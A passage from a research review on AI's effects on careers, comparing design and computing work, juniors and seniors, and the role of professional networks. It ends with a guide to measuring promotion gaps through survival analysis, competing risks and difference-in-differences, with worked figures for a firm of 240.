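where g is the percentage gain in productivity, s is the percentage increase in the number of people doing the job, and ε measures how strongly demand responds to a lower price. With ε = 2 and a productivity gain of 20%, pay rises by 5% if 10% more people enter and falls by 5% if 30% more do.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used language models to rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. They estimate that easier entry matters less in the most expert occupations, because few people are close to qualifying even with AI's help. A leading structural engineer might therefore have less to fear from newcomers than a mid-level web designer. In their simulation, productivity gains outweigh the effect of easier entry, and pay differences between occupations grow. They warn that a language model's ratings of how much easier AI makes a task are hard to check.

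#### Product managers doing design work

The trial by Stewart and colleagues offers a small example of AI opening design to non-designers. They work at Figma, which sells a widely used design program and Figma Make, the AI tool tested in the trial. They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who usually decide what a product should do but don't design its screens. A randomly chosen half of each group could use Figma Make. Everyone tried to convert an app to dark mode, add a menu item and create a comment panel that opened when clicked.

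| Effect of access to Figma Make | Product designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the comment panel | +2 points (not significant) | +38 points |
| Time for all three tasks | 7.5 minutes less (17%) | 23 minutes less (35%) |

The designers' time saving is uncertain, because in a second analysis it fell to three minutes and was no longer statistically significant. In that analysis, managers without AI took an estimated 26.5 minutes longer than designers without it, and AI saved the managers an estimated 22 of those minutes. The times include only completed tasks, and AI changed which managers completed them, so the comparison is not exact.

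Figma Make took over work that was hard for the managers but routine for the designers. The researchers supplied a picture of the finished design, so the tool did not have to come up with one. Participants needed at least two years' experience and most had ten or more, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects beginners.

### Visual artists and product designers

Of the 378 visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. Their bosses and clients were much more divided. About a third of the artists reported being encouraged to use it, a third reported being discouraged, and a third reported neither. The encouragement tended to come from employers. One artist's former boss said that employees who wanted a future at the company needed to embrace AI, even though every department that tried it had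 found it did some things much worse.

Ninety per cent of the artists said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn money, and 54% said it had reduced their income. A third faced shorter deadlines. A few had benefited, including an illustrator and printer who gained customers looking for handmade work.

These figures probably overstate the average artist's opposition. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited many participants through artists' social networks. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on their workplaces, which gave people with strong complaints more reason to reply. The artists also had to judge for themselves why work had disappeared, because clients seldom explain why they stop hiring someone.

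Product designers are much more willing to use AI. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 91% of designers used it at least weekly. A studio that employs both illustrators and interface designers could therefore have two groups in one design department that differ greatly in their willingness to use AI.

#### Who expects to become more valuable

UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026) surveyed 1,478 designers and people in related jobs in March and April. It asked how they thought AI would affect their role over the next two years, and how much of their building time they spent using AI to generate code they might not fully understand.

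| Role | More valuable | Less secure | About half or more of building time on such code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design engineers | 50% | 11% | 81% |
| Lead and principal designers | 43% | 20% | 57% |
| Managers and directors | 35% | 24% | 47% |
| Individual designers | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| Researchers | 17% | 39% | 26% |

UX Tools highlights the contrast between design engineers and researchers, but only 23 researchers took part, so the 17% represents four people. The contrast between design engineers and individual designers, 50% to 25%, is more reliable. Neither group is made up of ordinary programmers, so the survey compares roles within and around design, not design with computing. UX Tools recruited respondents through its newsletter, social media and sponsors, which probably attracted people who like new tools.

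The design engineers' optimism fits the expertise argument. If AI handles routine code, their remaining work is to decide how a product should look and work, and to judge whether the code achieves that. But employers may simply have already wanted people who could both design and code.

#### Freelancers and architects

Freelancers also differ from one another. In the UX Tools survey, 36% of independent workers said AI was now central to how they worked, compared with 35% in large companies and 29% in agencies. But among the visual artists Jiang and colleagues studied, those whose clients or bosses discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or people who dealt directly with clients. The type of work the client is buying seems to matter more than whether the designer is self-employed. For example, a start-up that needs an app prototype quickly may welcome AI, while a collector who commissions a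 portrait probably won't.

None of these surveys gives separate results for architects. Results for interface designers are a weak substitute, because architects must follow building regulations and cannot quickly correct a finished building.

### Technical and writing-based research

Among academics, technical and less technical work can be compared on the same outcome. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They identified likely AI users from words that became much more common in titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the published articles of likely users in each group with those of similar researchers whose writing did not change in this way.

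| Group | Estimated increase in articles, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers (up to seven years since first publication) | 82% |
| Senior researchers | 64% |
| Coding-intensive subfields | 97% |
| Writing-intensive subfields | 62% |

The number of articles rose most among early-career and technical researchers, but the technical result is fragile. Only 2% of the sample worked in coding-intensive subfields, and the increases in economics, psychology and the other social sciences were almost identical, at 69–72%. The method also detects AI use only in writing, so it cannot show whether researchers whose abstracts changed also used AI for code.

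Researchers in writing-intensive subfields published in journals that ranked about 3% higher on average. Those in coding-intensive subfields showed no significant change in journal rank, so their advantage was only in quantity. Early-career researchers did not move to significantly better journals either.

Self-selection may explain some of these gains, since researchers who adopt AI may already be planning to publish more. Social science also has no real counterpart to graphic design. Researchers in the writing-intensive group write arguments for expert reviewers, who are unlikely to reject a paper because its author used AI to improve the English.

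### Discipline and seniority together

Researchers have measured output far more often in computing than in design, so the type of evidence differs across the four combinations of discipline and seniority.

| | Computational disciplines | Design disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | Measurement: larger percentage gains in output than more experienced colleagues in the Copilot trials, but fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | Opinion: 25% of individual designers, whatever their experience, expect to become more valuable, according to UX Tools |
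| Senior | Measurement: smaller percentage gains than juniors in the Copilot trials, but larger gains than beginners in the GitHub study | Opinion: 43% of lead and principal designers expect to become more valuable, according to UX Tools. Measurement: a small, uncertain time saving among mostly experienced designers, according to Stewart and colleagues |

The cell for junior designers is the weakest. Even the opinion figure is only a rough guide to juniors, because an individual designer manages nobody but may have twenty years' experience. Another hint is GDC's finding that 74% of students hoping to work in games were worried about their job prospects, citing a lack of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced people who had been laid off, and AI. But the survey included only about 50 students, and their worries cover the whole games industry.

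In design and games, senior people are also more likely to report using AI. In GDC's survey, 47% of upper management used AI at work, compared with 36% of studio directors and 29% of people in lower ranks. LogRocket, a software company, reports that 85% of design leaders and 78% of hands-on designers use it. In games, this may be partly because managers write more emails and plans, and using AI for those is less controversial than using it for art.

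The table allows comparisons between juniors and seniors in computing, and between opinions within design. It cannot show whether a junior programmer gains more from AI than a junior designer, because a 27% rise in pull requests and a 25% share of optimistic designers have no common scale.

### Whether the line between design and programming is fading

Many designers now produce working code. *The year designers stopped being just designers* (2026), an article about the *AI in Design Report 2026*, reports that 50% of designers have released AI-generated code in a live product. Only 20% of them called themselves design engineers. In the UX Tools survey, 59% of respondents had used AI to build a tool or app for themselves in the previous six months.

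Most of the code seems to stay close to design. UIUX Showcase's *AI in Design Report 2026* (2026) lists visual polish, fixes to buttons and other components, accessibility improvements, translation and animation. A designer can judge much of this work, such as the spacing around a payment button, by looking at the screen, whereas a serious fault in the code that stores customers' card details may be invisible.

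Use of AI-generated code of this kind is also uneven. In the UX Tools survey, 38% of respondents spent none of their building time on it, and 65% of individual designers spent less than about half. Only 1.4% of all respondents trusted AI output with no oversight. If a designer cannot review the code, an engineer has to, so the design team can take on a task while engineers remain responsible for checking it. Among the Milan students, who will soon enter the profession, only 7% had used AI to create games, software or apps.

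Job advertisements show little sign that employers want the same AI skills from everyone. For *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, Hilman and Koltai (2026) collected advertisements in ten countries between December 2025 and May 2026. In every country, about three-quarters to four-fifths of AI-related vacancies were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The most AI-intensive jobs required much the same skills, such as Python programming and data analysis, but these requirements had not spread widely to other occupations.

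That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hilman and Koltai searched for terms related to AI, data science and data analytics. Their search was likely to find an advertisement for a data scientist who needs Python, but to miss a design job whose advertisement doesn't mention AI, even if the employer expects the designer to use Figma Make. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that designers are not becoming data scientists more strongly than the conclusion that they are not learning to build interfaces.

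The line between computational and design work is fading for small changes to what users see, where a designer can describe the change, an agent can write it and both can check the result. It remains clear for code whose faults don't appear on the screen, and for illustration and other work that clients value because a person made it. A designer has automatic tests for part of the work of correcting an app's menus, but almost none for inventing a brand's visual style.

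## Whether professional networks soften the effects

Colleagues, mentors and outside contacts help people learn about AI and find new jobs, but there is little direct evidence that they protect careers from AI's harmful effects. AI seems to replace some of the practical help a network provides, which benefits people who had little such help. But it may also give juniors less reason to build the ties they will later need for promotion.

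### Four things a network can do

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 1986, Kelley and Caplan tried to find out why Bell Labs, a leading research laboratory, had so many outstanding staff. The two researchers found that its stars actively built networks for exchanging ideas and help. They had expected the stars to be cleverer than their colleagues.

A network could help the junior data analyst at the retailer in four ways. A former classmate might mention an agent that writes good queries. A colleague could help check a result by asking whether it includes refunds. A sales manager could sponsor the analyst by telling the promotion committee that the analyst's work changed a decision. If the retailer cuts its data team, an acquaintance from a conference might know of a vacancy elsewhere.

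AI can replace only some of this help. It can check a query, but it can't vouch for the analyst in front of the committee. One contact seldom provides all four kinds of help. The classmate knows about tools but has no influence at the retailer, and the sales manager may know nothing about queries. Two people with ten contacts each can therefore have very different protection.

### Buffering as an interaction

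A simple equation separates buffering, in which a stronger network reduces AI's harm, from the general benefit of having a network:

progress = a + b(AI) + c(network) + d(AI × network)

Suppose progress = a + b × AI + c × network + d × AI × network, where progress is the chance of promotion within three years, AI is 1 for people in exposed jobs and 0 for everyone else, and network is the number of mentors. Then a is the chance of promotion for somebody with no exposure and no mentors, b is the effect of exposure on somebody with no mentors, and c is the effect of each mentor for people in unexposed jobs. The interaction coefficient, d, is the amount by which each mentor changes the effect of exposure, so the effect of exposure on any one person is b + d × network.

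If exposure lowers the chance of promotion by 6 points for somebody with no mentors, and each mentor offsets 2 points, then b is −6 and d is 2. Exposure then lowers the chance by 4 points for somebody with one mentor and 2 points for somebody with two, and has no effect for somebody with three. The table also uses assumed values of 30% for a and 5 points for c.

| Mentors | Not exposed | Exposed, mentors buffer (d = 2) | Exposed, mentors help everyone equally (d = 0) |
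|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 38% | 34% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% | 39% |

In the last column, people with three mentors still do much better than people with none, but both groups lose the same 6 points to AI. A company that looked only at its exposed staff would see well-mentored people ahead with or without buffering, and might wrongly conclude that mentors protect people from AI. It has to compare exposed staff with unexposed staff. With buffering, three mentors add 15 points for someone in an unexposed job and 21 points for someone in an exposed one, and the 6-point difference is the buffering effect.

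Buffering can also make a workplace less equal. In the example, the gap between people with three mentors and people with none grows from 15 points to 21, because AI hurts only the second group. If AI raised everyone's chances instead, a positive d would still widen the gap, since well-connected people would gain most. AI narrows the gap only when d is negative, for example when AI provides help that well-connected people already had.

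The answer can also depend on whether the company measures absolute or relative change. Suppose AI cuts the chance of promotion from 10% to 5% for people with weak networks and from 40% to 30% for people with strong ones. Strong networks soften the relative loss, which is a quarter instead of half, but not the absolute loss, which is 10 percentage points instead of 5.

### Learning about useful tools

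Past collaboration with computer scientists or people experienced in AI strongly predicted whether scientists adopted AI, even before chatbots were widely available. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, paired scientists who adopted AI with comparable scientists who did not. They used publications from all the sciences between 1980 and 2020, when AI mostly meant specialised machine learning.

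Bianchini and colleagues attribute this to "about-knowledge", a rough idea of what another field can do. A biologist who talks to someone who builds image-recognition models might realise that such a model could count cells, without knowing how to build one. Contacts seemed to matter in more fields than equipment did. Having powerful computers nearby was associated with adoption in only a few fields, such as chemistry and medicine.

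A contact can introduce someone to a tool without teaching them how to use it. Only about half of the scientists who tried AI kept using it in their research. Those whose first AI projects involved very many computer scientists seemed less likely to continue, probably because they had relied on other people's skills.

Seniors also learned about tools from juniors. Bianchini and colleagues found that scientists who had worked with early-career researchers, identified as people publishing for the first time, were more likely to adopt AI. Contact with juniors can therefore be part of what makes a senior's network valuable.

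These results are correlations, and scientists who already planned to use AI may have sought out computer scientists to work with. People also need less help getting started with a chatbot than with machine learning. But newer tools still spread unevenly. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers in February and March, 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use the agents. Well-informed colleagues may be one reason, but top universities also have more money and may do more research that suits agents.

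### Whether AI replaces help from other people

Economics is unusually well suited to studying this question because some economists have research assistants to clean data and write code, while others do that work themselves. In *Equalizing or Polarizing?* (2026), Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang examined whether AI had changed the value of that support. They combined records of working papers and journal articles from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, with signs of AI-assisted writing and a survey of 227 academic economists, according to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap*.

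After ChatGPT's release, economists without research assistants published a larger share of their papers in leading journals. Researchers on smaller teams also showed signs of producing more working papers and publishing them faster. Across all the economists, the evidence that AI had raised the number of working papers was weak.

Jiang and Wang then compared economists with different levels of exposure to AI. Greater exposure was associated with a smaller output gap between people with and without research assistants, but a larger gap between seniors and juniors. Juniors used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents, so heavier use does not explain the seniors' growing lead. Jiang and Wang conclude that seniors got more out of the AI they used.

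Their model explains both results. AI makes it easier to carry out research, which helps most where nobody else was available to do the work. It also makes accumulated expertise more valuable, because an economist who knows which questions are worth asking can now pursue more of them. In the model, gaps can narrow at first and widen later if AI becomes better at conceptual work.

The narrower gap between economists with and without assistants is evidence that AI can replace practical help, which corresponds to a negative d in the equation. It does not show that AI can replace a whole network, since assistants supply labour and rarely have the influence to get their employer promoted. The wider seniority gap is harder to interpret because senior economists have more expertise but have also had longer to get to know editors and potential co-authors, and either advantage could raise the return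 on AI.

#### Juniors' gains in other social sciences

Filimonovic and colleagues seem to contradict the seniority result, because they found that early-career researchers' output rose by a larger percentage than seniors'. Both findings could be right if Jiang and Wang's gap is the absolute difference in output, which would still grow if seniors started with more than about 1.3 times as many articles as early-career researchers. Seniors' articles also appeared in journals that ranked about 1.5% higher in 2025, although the difference from early-career researchers was not statistically significant.

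Filimonovic and colleagues also found larger gains in output in countries whose languages are distant from English. Researchers there may have had fewer colleagues who could correct their English. If so, AI again gave them help that better-placed researchers already had.

#### What happens to the assistants

Working as a research assistant gives a junior training, a reference letter and a professional connection to a senior economist who knows their work. If AI allows economists to manage without assistants, the changes that narrow the gap among economists could harm the juniors who would have worked for them.

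So far there is little sign of a collapse in the use of research assistants. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used language models to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 NBER working papers issued between 2018 and October 2026. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards. Part of that fall may be a return to normal after unusually high figures in 2021 and 2022. In most of the series, the decline was also no larger where more authors reported using AI.

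NBER's small series of papers on statistical methods is an exception. Between 29% and 52% of its papers thanked an assistant each year from 2018 to 2025. In 2026, only 2 of 28 did, and 8 of the 28 disclosed AI use. Wallsten noticed this after inspecting every field, so it could be chance. Papers also appear long after their research begins, so the effects of agents may not be visible yet.

*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) found that AI use and research assistants tend to appear together. Across 24 series of economics papers, economists named 0.55 more assistants on papers that disclosed AI use than on their other papers. Papers without a disclosure named an average of 0.83. The whole difference came from papers where AI was used for work such as coding and data preparation. Papers where it was used only for writing named no more assistants than usual.

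Fourie's explanation is that economists take on bigger projects when the work takes less time. Suppose an assistant needs 10 hours to prepare each dataset, so a study with three datasets takes 30 hours. If AI cuts the time to 6 hours per dataset, the same study takes 18 hours, but if the economist decides to use six datasets, it takes 36. One economist can therefore use AI in place of an assistant they never had, while another uses it to give existing assistants more work.

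Comparing papers by the same economist removes differences in wealth and politeness between economists, but not differences between their projects. An ambitious study may lead an economist both to use AI and to assemble a large team. When Fourie excludes papers that name more than eight assistants, the estimated number of extra assistants falls by about two-fifths. Acknowledgements also don't show how many hours an assistant worked, what they learned or whether the economist later recommended them.

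### Whether juniors who ask AI stop building ties

Asking a colleague for help takes time and can make a person look incompetent, whereas AI answers at once and leaves no favor to return. But people get to know each other through small requests. A junior employee who never asks senior colleagues for help may have nobody to speak for them when they are considered for promotion.

Chow and colleagues tested part of this worry by asking 248 knowledge workers to read short descriptions of tasks done with or without AI and say how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. Participants said they would be less likely to ask after tasks done with AI, especially brainstorming. Individual contributors' ties were more vulnerable than managers'. Since individual contributors include most juniors, AI could weaken the networks of the people who most need to build them.

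However, the participants were responding to imaginary situations, and people who expect to ask for less help may behave differently under a real deadline. Evidence from actual workplaces is mixed. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more closely with AI sought less help. They also cite research that linked frequent AI use to loneliness but found that it prompted employees to help their colleagues more, perhaps because they missed the contact.

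The effect may also change over the first weeks in a job. Among new employees at knowledge-intensive firms in Taiwan, AI exposure was associated with a greater initial capacity to absorb new knowledge, but that capacity then developed less favourably over ten days. The greater initial capacity made people more willing to share what they knew, while the later decline made them less willing.

Asking seniors fewer questions doesn't necessarily weaken a junior's ties to them. The Brazilian juniors who took their basic questions to AI still went to seniors about company rules and system design. A senior may think more highly of a junior who asks one good question about design than of one who asks ten about syntax. Ties are more likely to weaken when juniors stop asking seniors questions altogether.

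#### Why seniors might withdraw

Seniors also decide whether to form ties with juniors. Fourie notes that Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that juniors receive more feedback when they work near experienced colleagues. Garicano and Rayo argue that seniors will train juniors only if the juniors' useful work makes up for the effort of supervising them. Suppose a junior saves a senior five hours a week but needs three hours of teaching. If AI could do the same work with one hour of checking, the senior would save four hours by using AI and only two by working with the junior. A senior thinking only about this week's work would choose AI, and the junior would lose a teacher and a possible sponsor.

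#### The price of being open about AI

In Chow and colleagues' experiment, people intended to ask coworkers for more help when they used AI in a shared workspace where others could see them using it. A coworker who sees a junior analyst struggling to get a sensible query out of an agent can offer advice, and the analyst has an easy way to start a conversation.

Mentors may be less willing to recommend juniors who are open about using AI, though, which would limit how much mentoring can soften its effects on juniors' careers. Chow and colleagues cite research by the software company Atlassian, which found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. Company culture seemed to affect the size of this penalty. Art directors may blacklist illustrators they catch using AI, so a wide network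 could even spread the damage.

### A way to another job

The strongest evidence that networks help people change jobs comes from experiments on LinkedIn. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million members, so that some saw more people with many mutual contacts and others saw more people with few. During the experiments, members formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

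The results, published in 2022, showed that weak ties led to more job moves than strong ones, although acquaintances with some mutual contacts helped more than near-strangers. When the researchers measured the strength of a tie by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. The usual explanation is that acquaintances hear about vacancies that a person and their close colleagues don't.

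The researchers counted a tie as leading to a job when two members had been connected for at least a year and one joined a company where the other had worked for at least a year. The contact might not have recommended the member or even mentioned the vacancy. But because LinkedIn varied its suggestions at random, differences in ambition or talent cannot explain why members who received more weak ties changed jobs more often.

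Weak ties increased job moves in more digital industries, while strong ties did so in less digital ones. This may be useful to a junior developer, but it doesn't compare computational and design disciplines, since an interface designer at a software company also works in a digital industry.

The experiments ended before ChatGPT's release and did not measure exposure to AI. They therefore provide evidence about the general benefit of a network (c), but not about how that benefit changes with exposure to AI (d). Contacts might become more valuable when AI reduces junior hiring, because vacancies are harder to find. They might also become less valuable, because a junior analyst whose acquaintances are all analysts will hear of fewer jobs if every firm cuts back at once. In that case, acquaintances in less exposed occupations would offer better protection.

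### The closest test of buffering

Ghouri, Chin and Hussain (2026), in *Rethinking Career Sustainability Through the Lens of AI Affordance*, come closest to estimating the interaction. They surveyed 490 expatriates who worked with AI in China to examine whether knowledge sharing changed the relation between AI and a sustainable career. They considered explicit knowledge, which people can write down (such as the retailer's rule on refunds), and tacit knowledge, which people mostly pick up by working together (such as which sales figures the manager will distrust).

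Both kinds of sharing reduced the career disruption associated with AI, which is consistent with buffering. However, the survey measured career sustainability, not promotions. Knowledge sharing is also only part of what a network does, and it can come from an employer's training course. Colleagues may simply be more willing to share knowledge with expatriates who have promising careers.

The main result is also puzzling. Ghouri and colleagues report a U-shaped relation between AI and career sustainability, which would mean that moderate levels of AI are worst for careers. Yet they say moderate levels help people adapt and learn, while higher levels bring insecurity and confusion about roles, which describes an upside-down U. Leaders could not safely use the study to decide how much AI is too much.

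### Whether networks widen the gap between juniors and seniors

Senior workers have had more years to build contacts, so networks could widen the seniority gap instead of narrowing it. This would happen only if senior workers have more of the contacts who help people benefit from AI or reduce its harm to them.

Professional networks seem unlikely to soften AI's effects on seniors by spreading knowledge of tools, at least among economists, because the juniors in Jiang and Wang's study already used AI more than the seniors did. They also seem unlikely to do so through practical help, because AI narrowed the gap between people with and without support. Networks could more plausibly help seniors through sponsorship and new jobs. A senior designer who has worked at four studios probably knows more people who could recommend them than a graduate does, and AI cannot supply those recommendations.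 None of the studies measures whether such contacts protect seniors from AI, so the case for a mentoring scheme rests mainly on the general benefits of mentors.

None of them tests seniority, discipline and networks together, either. Such a study would need to compare people with high and low exposure, strong and weak networks, junior and senior posts, and computational and design work, which makes 16 groups. A company with 400 employees spread evenly across these groups would have 25 people in each. If 10% were promoted in a year, each group would have two or three promotions, too few to tell whether networks had softened the effects or the differences were due to chance.

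## Measuring the gap and testing whether AI is behind it

A company can measure most of these gaps with records it already keeps, but a small company rarely makes enough promotions in a year to show whether AI caused a change. A company should first define its groups, then decide what to record, collect figures from before it adopted AI, and only then compare. For example, a firm of 240 people might have 60 juniors and 100 seniors in its software department, and 30 juniors and 50 seniors in its design department.

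### Choosing the groups before seeing the results

The firm should write down who counts as junior, senior, software and design before anyone looks at promotion figures. A manager who sees the results first can nearly always find a grouping that shows a striking gap. Comparing each of the firm's four groups with its own past on seven measures takes 28 comparisons. If nothing had changed and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 76%. The firm should therefore name one main measure in advance and treat the others as clues.

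Each person stays in the group they started the year in. A junior who becomes a senior in June still counts as a junior for that year, and a designer who starts writing code still counts as a designer. Otherwise the best juniors would drop out of the junior figures once they were promoted.

Job titles are a poor basis for the groups because the work behind a title changes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and estimated the share of work in each that AI could speed up. That share declined, and from the third quarter of 2023 about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising different jobs and about 39% from firms changing the tasks within the same kind of job. Most of the change in senior advertisements came from firms advertising different jobs, while junior advertisements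 changed in both ways. A firm that compares its junior designers of 2023 and 2026 may be comparing two different jobs, so it should keep a short list of each group's main tasks with each year's figures.

### What to record

The firm needs seven measures for each level in each discipline.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Access | The date each person could first use each tool |
| Use | Whether they use it, how often, since when and for which tasks |
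| Unassisted skill | The score on a short task without AI, twice a year |
| Review time | Reviewers' hours per junior, including corrections, in one sample week each quarter |
| Promotion | The date each person entered their grade, and the date they left it or the fact that they are still waiting |
| Pay | Base pay, bonuses and shares |
| Departures | The date, and whether the person resigned or the firm dismissed them |

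Access to AI is a better basis for comparison than use because the firm controls access. People choose how much to use a tool, and their reasons may also affect their careers. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees and found that those with more autonomy and more varied work were more likely to use AI. Autonomy and variety both rose with rank. On a five-point scale of autonomy, analysts averaged 3.67 and directors 4.16. If the firm's juniors use AI less than its seniors, it may be because they have less freedom to experiment.

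The test of unassisted skill should require the kind of judgement that a senior needs. A junior developer might have 45 minutes to find the faults in a short program, while a junior designer might criticise a checkout page and sketch a better one. Whoever marks the work should not know who did it or when. Because software and design scores are not directly comparable, the firm can compare how much each group's scores have changed from its own baseline.

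Everyone should take the test, during working hours and with no effect on pay. If the firm asks for volunteers, it will mostly test people who are comfortable working without AI. In METR's later experiment, 30–50% of developers held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

The time it takes to review someone's work is easy to overlook because it comes out of a colleague's week. If each of the 30 design juniors needs three hours of review a week instead of two, the department's seniors together spend another 30 hours a week reviewing.

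### A baseline from before adoption

Without figures from before adoption, a firm cannot tell whether a gap opened with AI or already existed. A firm that has already adopted AI can still reconstruct much of its baseline. Personnel records usually cover several years of promotions, pay and departures, and time stamps on code reviews or design comments give a rough idea of past review time. The firm cannot reconstruct how skilled employees were without AI, so it should test their unassisted skill now, before it adopts another tool.

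A single survey after adoption can be misleading. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) describes a survey of developers at two points in time. Both times, developers who reported a better experience of their work with AI also reported larger productivity gains. But the researchers found no significant relation between changes in experience and changes in productivity from one survey to the next. Lasting differences between people, such as general enthusiasm for AI, could explain that pattern. A firm that had run only one of the surveys might have tried to raise productivity by improving developers' experience, with little reason to expect that to work.

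### Time to promotion

The average wait among people who have been promoted is misleading because it leaves out everyone still waiting. Among juniors hired in January 2024 and promoted by December 2026, for example, nobody can have waited more than three years, however slow promotion has become.

A survival curve avoids this problem by showing the share of people still waiting after each year in the post. The table gives an example with 20 juniors who joined at different times.

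| Year in post | Juniors who could be followed that year | Promoted | Share not promoted that year | Share still waiting since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 75% | 54% |

Only 15 juniors appear in the second year because two had been promoted and three had joined too recently to have a second year. Statisticians call those three "censored" because the firm knows that they waited at least a year but not how long they will wait. Another four are censored before the third year. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way of drawing the curve, multiplies the share still waiting each year, so 90% × 80% × 75% gives 54% still waiting after three years and 46% promoted. Dividing the seven promotions by the 20 juniors would give only 35%, which is too low because seven of the juniors have not yet had three years to be promoted.

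The firm can draw separate curves for juniors who started before and after adoption, then compare them at the same point. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* reports points on a similar curve for professors. Fewer than about 10% became associate professors within five years of their PhD, and 80% had done so after about 11 years.

#### Why leavers count

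If the seven juniors who dropped out of the table had resigned, the Kaplan–Meier method would still give 46%, because it treats them as having the same prospects as those who remain. But someone who has resigned can no longer become a senior at this firm. Of the 20 juniors, seven were promoted, seven left and six are still waiting, so the true share promoted within three years is 35%.

Leaving is what statisticians call a competing event, because it prevents the event that the firm is measuring. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain how to allow for it. For each year, the firm takes the share of the original group who have neither left nor won promotion, multiplies it by that year's promotion rate among them, and adds up the results:

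(100% × 2/20) + (75% × 3/15) + (40% × 2/8) = 10% + 15% + 10% = 35%

The error grows as more people leave. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from Danish hip replacements, where a patient's death rules out a later repair. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of failures was 4.3% after five years and 8.5% after ten, compared with 4.1% and 7.2% after allowing for deaths.

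Ranstam and colleagues still think that the Kaplan–Meier figure suits a patient who is deciding whether to have the operation, while the other suits people planning a health service. Similarly, the 46% is more useful to a junior who intends to stay, and the 35% to a firm working out how many seniors it will produce. But the 46% may mislead the junior, because those who left may have had quite different prospects from those who stayed. Some people resign because the firm has passed them over, and others because a rival has offered them a senior post.

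Some promotion studies treat people who leave as if they were still waiting for promotion, as *The impact of a faculty development program* does for university staff. This is reasonable only when few people leave or when leaving is unrelated to promotion. In *Factors associated with academic-medicine faculty attrition before promotion to senior rank*, Pérez, Freeman and colleagues (2026) found that, among 34,478 US medical academics, women were more likely than men to leave before reaching a senior rank. A promotion curve that treated these leavers as still waiting could therefore make women's prospects look better than they were.

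Old records can also omit people who left. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025) includes only employees who joined the company it studied from March 2016, because the company had no data on earlier departures. If the firm of 240 started its personnel system in 2020 and entered only current staff, everyone recorded from the 2017 intake had already stayed for about three years. Comparing that intake with recent hires would make it seem that juniors had started leaving sooner.

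### Comparing two years at the firm of 240

The firm gives AI tools to both departments at the start of a year and compares that year's junior promotions with the previous year's. It replaces every junior who leaves or is promoted, so the number of juniors stays the same.

| | Juniors | Promoted in the year before | Promoted in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 | 12 (20%) | 15 (25%) | +5 points |
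| Design | 30 | 6 (20%) | 3 (10%) | −10 points |
| Both | 90 | 18 (20%) | 18 (20%) | 0 |

The difference-in-differences is the change in design minus the change in software:

(10% − 20%) − (25% − 20%) = −15 percentage points

If design's promotion rate had risen as much as software's, it would have reached 25%, which is seven or eight promotions instead of three.

Such small numbers can change a great deal by chance. Even if each of the 30 design juniors still had a 20% chance of promotion, the department would make three promotions or fewer in about one year in eight. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range of underlying differences that fit the figures reasonably well. If the firm treats the two years as independent samples, the variance of each promotion rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n the number of juniors. The standard error, which measures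 the uncertainty in the −15, is the square root of the four variances added together:

√(0.20 × 0.80/30 + 0.10 × 0.90/30 + 0.20 × 0.80/60 + 0.25 × 0.75/60) ≈ 0.119

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 23 points, on either side of −15. It therefore runs from about −38 to +8.

#### What the firm may conclude

The firm can conclude that a gap opened, because juniors in the two departments had equal promotion rates one year, and the next year software's rate was two and a half times design's. These rates are based on a count of every junior in both departments, so they are not estimates. The gap is a good reason to look at the three or four design cases that came closest to promotion.

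The interval is too wide to show whether design juniors' underlying chances have fallen relative to software juniors'. It includes a small improvement and no change, but also a drop of 38 points, which would be disastrous for the design department.

Even if the firm were sure that the gap would last, it could not attribute it to AI. Both departments got the tools at once, so there is no comparison group without them. Losing a major design client that year could have produced the same figures. If only design had received the tools, the −15 would estimate their effect there, provided that promotion rates in the two departments would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

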